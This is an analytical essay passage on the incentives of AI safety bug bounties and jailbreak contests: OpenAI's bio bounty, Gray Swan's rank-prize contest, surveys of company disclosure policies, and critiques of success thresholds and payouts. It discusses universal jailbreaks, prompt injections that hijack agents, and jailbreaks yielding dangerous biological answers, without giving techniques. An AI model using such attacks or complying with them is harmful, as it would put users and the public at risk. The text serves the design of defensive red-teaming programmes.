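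When a tester comes across other people's leaked data, OpenAI instead requires them to stop, report it at once and delete all copies. This protects users, but the tester then has no further evidence to support a higher rating and must rely on OpenAI to judge how far an attacker could have gone.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that cleared ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that cleared them with several prompts. If a team could win both prizes, it had no reason to hold back the easier result, because the non-disclosure agreement kept rivals from learning it. The 2026 programmes offer only smaller awards "for partial wins" at OpenAI's discretion.

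Suppose a tester has a prompt that clears four of the five questions, and each further week of work costs $1,000 and has a 20% chance of clearing the fifth. If OpenAI would repair the weakness once it received the partial result, the award for that result would have to be about $40,700 to make reporting immediately as good as continuing. The award could be much smaller if OpenAI let the tester keep working on an unrepaired copy. Testers who can't predict the award at all have little reason to report a partial result early.

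### Prizes by rank

A contest that pays by rank has no dominant strategy in general, because a finding is valuable only if it moves its owner up the list. Suppose two contestants compete for a first prize of $60,000 and a second prize of $20,000. One of them holds a weaker attack worth 40 points, with a reserve price of $2,000, and a stronger attack worth 50 points, with a reserve price of $15,000. The contestant's gain depends on the rival's score:

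| Rival's score | Gain from submitting the weaker attack | Gain from submitting both |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $58,000 | $43,000 |
| 60 | $18,000 | $43,000 |
| 100 | $18,000 | $3,000 |

Submitting both attacks is best only if the rival scores between 40 and 90. Below that range the contestant would win without the second attack, and above it the contestant would lose even with it, so in either case the contestant does better to keep the second attack and sell it elsewhere.

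A live leaderboard makes this worse, since contestants can wait to see how much they need to submit. The leader has no reason to submit more until a rival catches up, and the rival has reason to wait until the last hour so that the leader can't respond.

A contestant can also earn more by using extra accounts. If there are three prizes but only one rival, who has 30 points, the contestant can submit the two attacks under different names and take both first and second prize. This raises the gain from $58,000 to $63,000.

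Splitting the prize pool by points removes this advantage, but contestants still can't estimate what a finding will pay without guessing how many points the others will earn.

An organiser can keep rank prizes and still make complete disclosure dominant by also paying enough for each finding. If every valid attack in the first example earned at least $15,000, the organiser could add rank prizes without discouraging disclosure, because submitting another attack never lowers a contestant's rank. The organiser would also have to stop people from entering twice.

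Some features of Gray Swan's contest reduce the problem under any formula. Contestants can't prepare for a scenario before its release, and Gray Swan can observe an attack that succeeds in its test environment even if the contestant never claims it. An attack on a simulated task may have little resale value, although the technique behind it could work on real products. Gray Swan also invites top performers to paid testing work, so a high rank is worth more than the prize alone.

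### The policies of other AI companies

Most AI companies tell outside testers much less than these four organisations do. Only 18% of the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues studied mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. The researchers sorted the companies into three groups:

| Approach to AI vulnerabilities | Companies | Typical members |
|---|---|---|
| Explains which AI reports it accepts | 46 (17%) | Model providers |
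| Accepts reports but doesn't mention AI | 115 (44%) | Makers of generative AI applications |
| Rejects AI reports or has no channel for reports | 103 (39%) | Data science companies |

A reporter who finds a prompt injection in a product from the middle group has to disclose it to learn whether it qualifies for the bounty. Because the reporter doesn't know the odds of being paid, comparing the posted bounty with the reserve price is no longer enough to decide whether to report.

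Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving AI companies and with academic research. Companies and academics concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, but most of the incidents concerned unsafe content. Only 45% of the policies that addressed harmful output put it in scope, compared with 90% of those that addressed model extraction. Companies generally clarified their rules for a type of AI vulnerability after researchers studied it and incidents occurred.

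The incidents come from a public database that journalists and others contribute to, so they probably overrepresent publicly visible failures. A data leak that a company fixes quietly would not appear there. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what the public notices than of which flaws cause the most harm.

### Criticism of AI safety bounties

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that existing programmes are too narrow and make it too hard to get paid. It objects to OpenAI's 50% rule mainly because an attack can do serious damage even if it rarely works. A malicious web page that hijacks 10% of the agents that visit it would produce about 1,000 hijackings in 10,000 visits, but the finding would fall well short of the threshold.

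A fixed threshold also makes payment depend on luck when an attack's true success rate is close to the threshold. If a reviewer tries an attack ten times and requires five successes, an attack that works 40% of the time passes in 37% of cases, while one that works 60% of the time fails in 17%. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, these errors fall to about 3% and 2%. Someone whose attack works 40% of the time also has reason to keep it secret and improve it, as with any other finding at an unpaid stage.

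OpenAI wants consistent results because it has to reproduce a flaw and check that a repair worked. Its rules, as quoted in the essay, still allow unreliable, high-impact attacks if the researcher can show that the result was not "a one-off fluke". The essay argues for a much lower threshold, or even a single success. Paying in proportion to the measured success rate would meet that objection without awarding the full bounty for a rare accident.

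OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks for a different reason. On its older programme page, it argues that safety problems in models are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company's explanation that it pays for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". But OpenAI pays $50,000 for some jailbreaks through its private bounties, so the exclusion is a choice about which jailbreaks to buy. Opening a public bounty to every jailbreak would bring in a huge number of similar prompts, and the developer would have to decide which were duplicates. The essay's narrower proposal, to pay for jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information, would avoid much of that.

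The essay also criticises low pay. When the essay was published, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the essay, OpenAI's systems were most likely already fairly robust, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why. Published examples would help testers avoid wasted work and let them check whether the company rates findings fairly.

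A $250 reward is too little to pay for much searching. If a search has a 5% chance of success, that reward covers a cost of $12.50, and the $7,500 maximum covers $375. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents now require much more technical skill than attacks on chatbots did, and that fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. Higher rewards may therefore be needed just to keep the same number of people searching.

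Private programmes exclude some people who might find vulnerabilities. The essay suggests letting newcomers without a track record show their skills in a test environment, under a non-disclosure agreement if necessary. Gray Swan's new Arena does something similar, with challenges for beginners, training certificates and a route to private work. OpenAI and Anthropic are understandably more selective with biological jailbreaks, since a successful tester ends up with a working method for getting dangerous answers. Careful selection reduces that risk, but people left out of the programme may discover the same method and be able to sell it only to other buyers.
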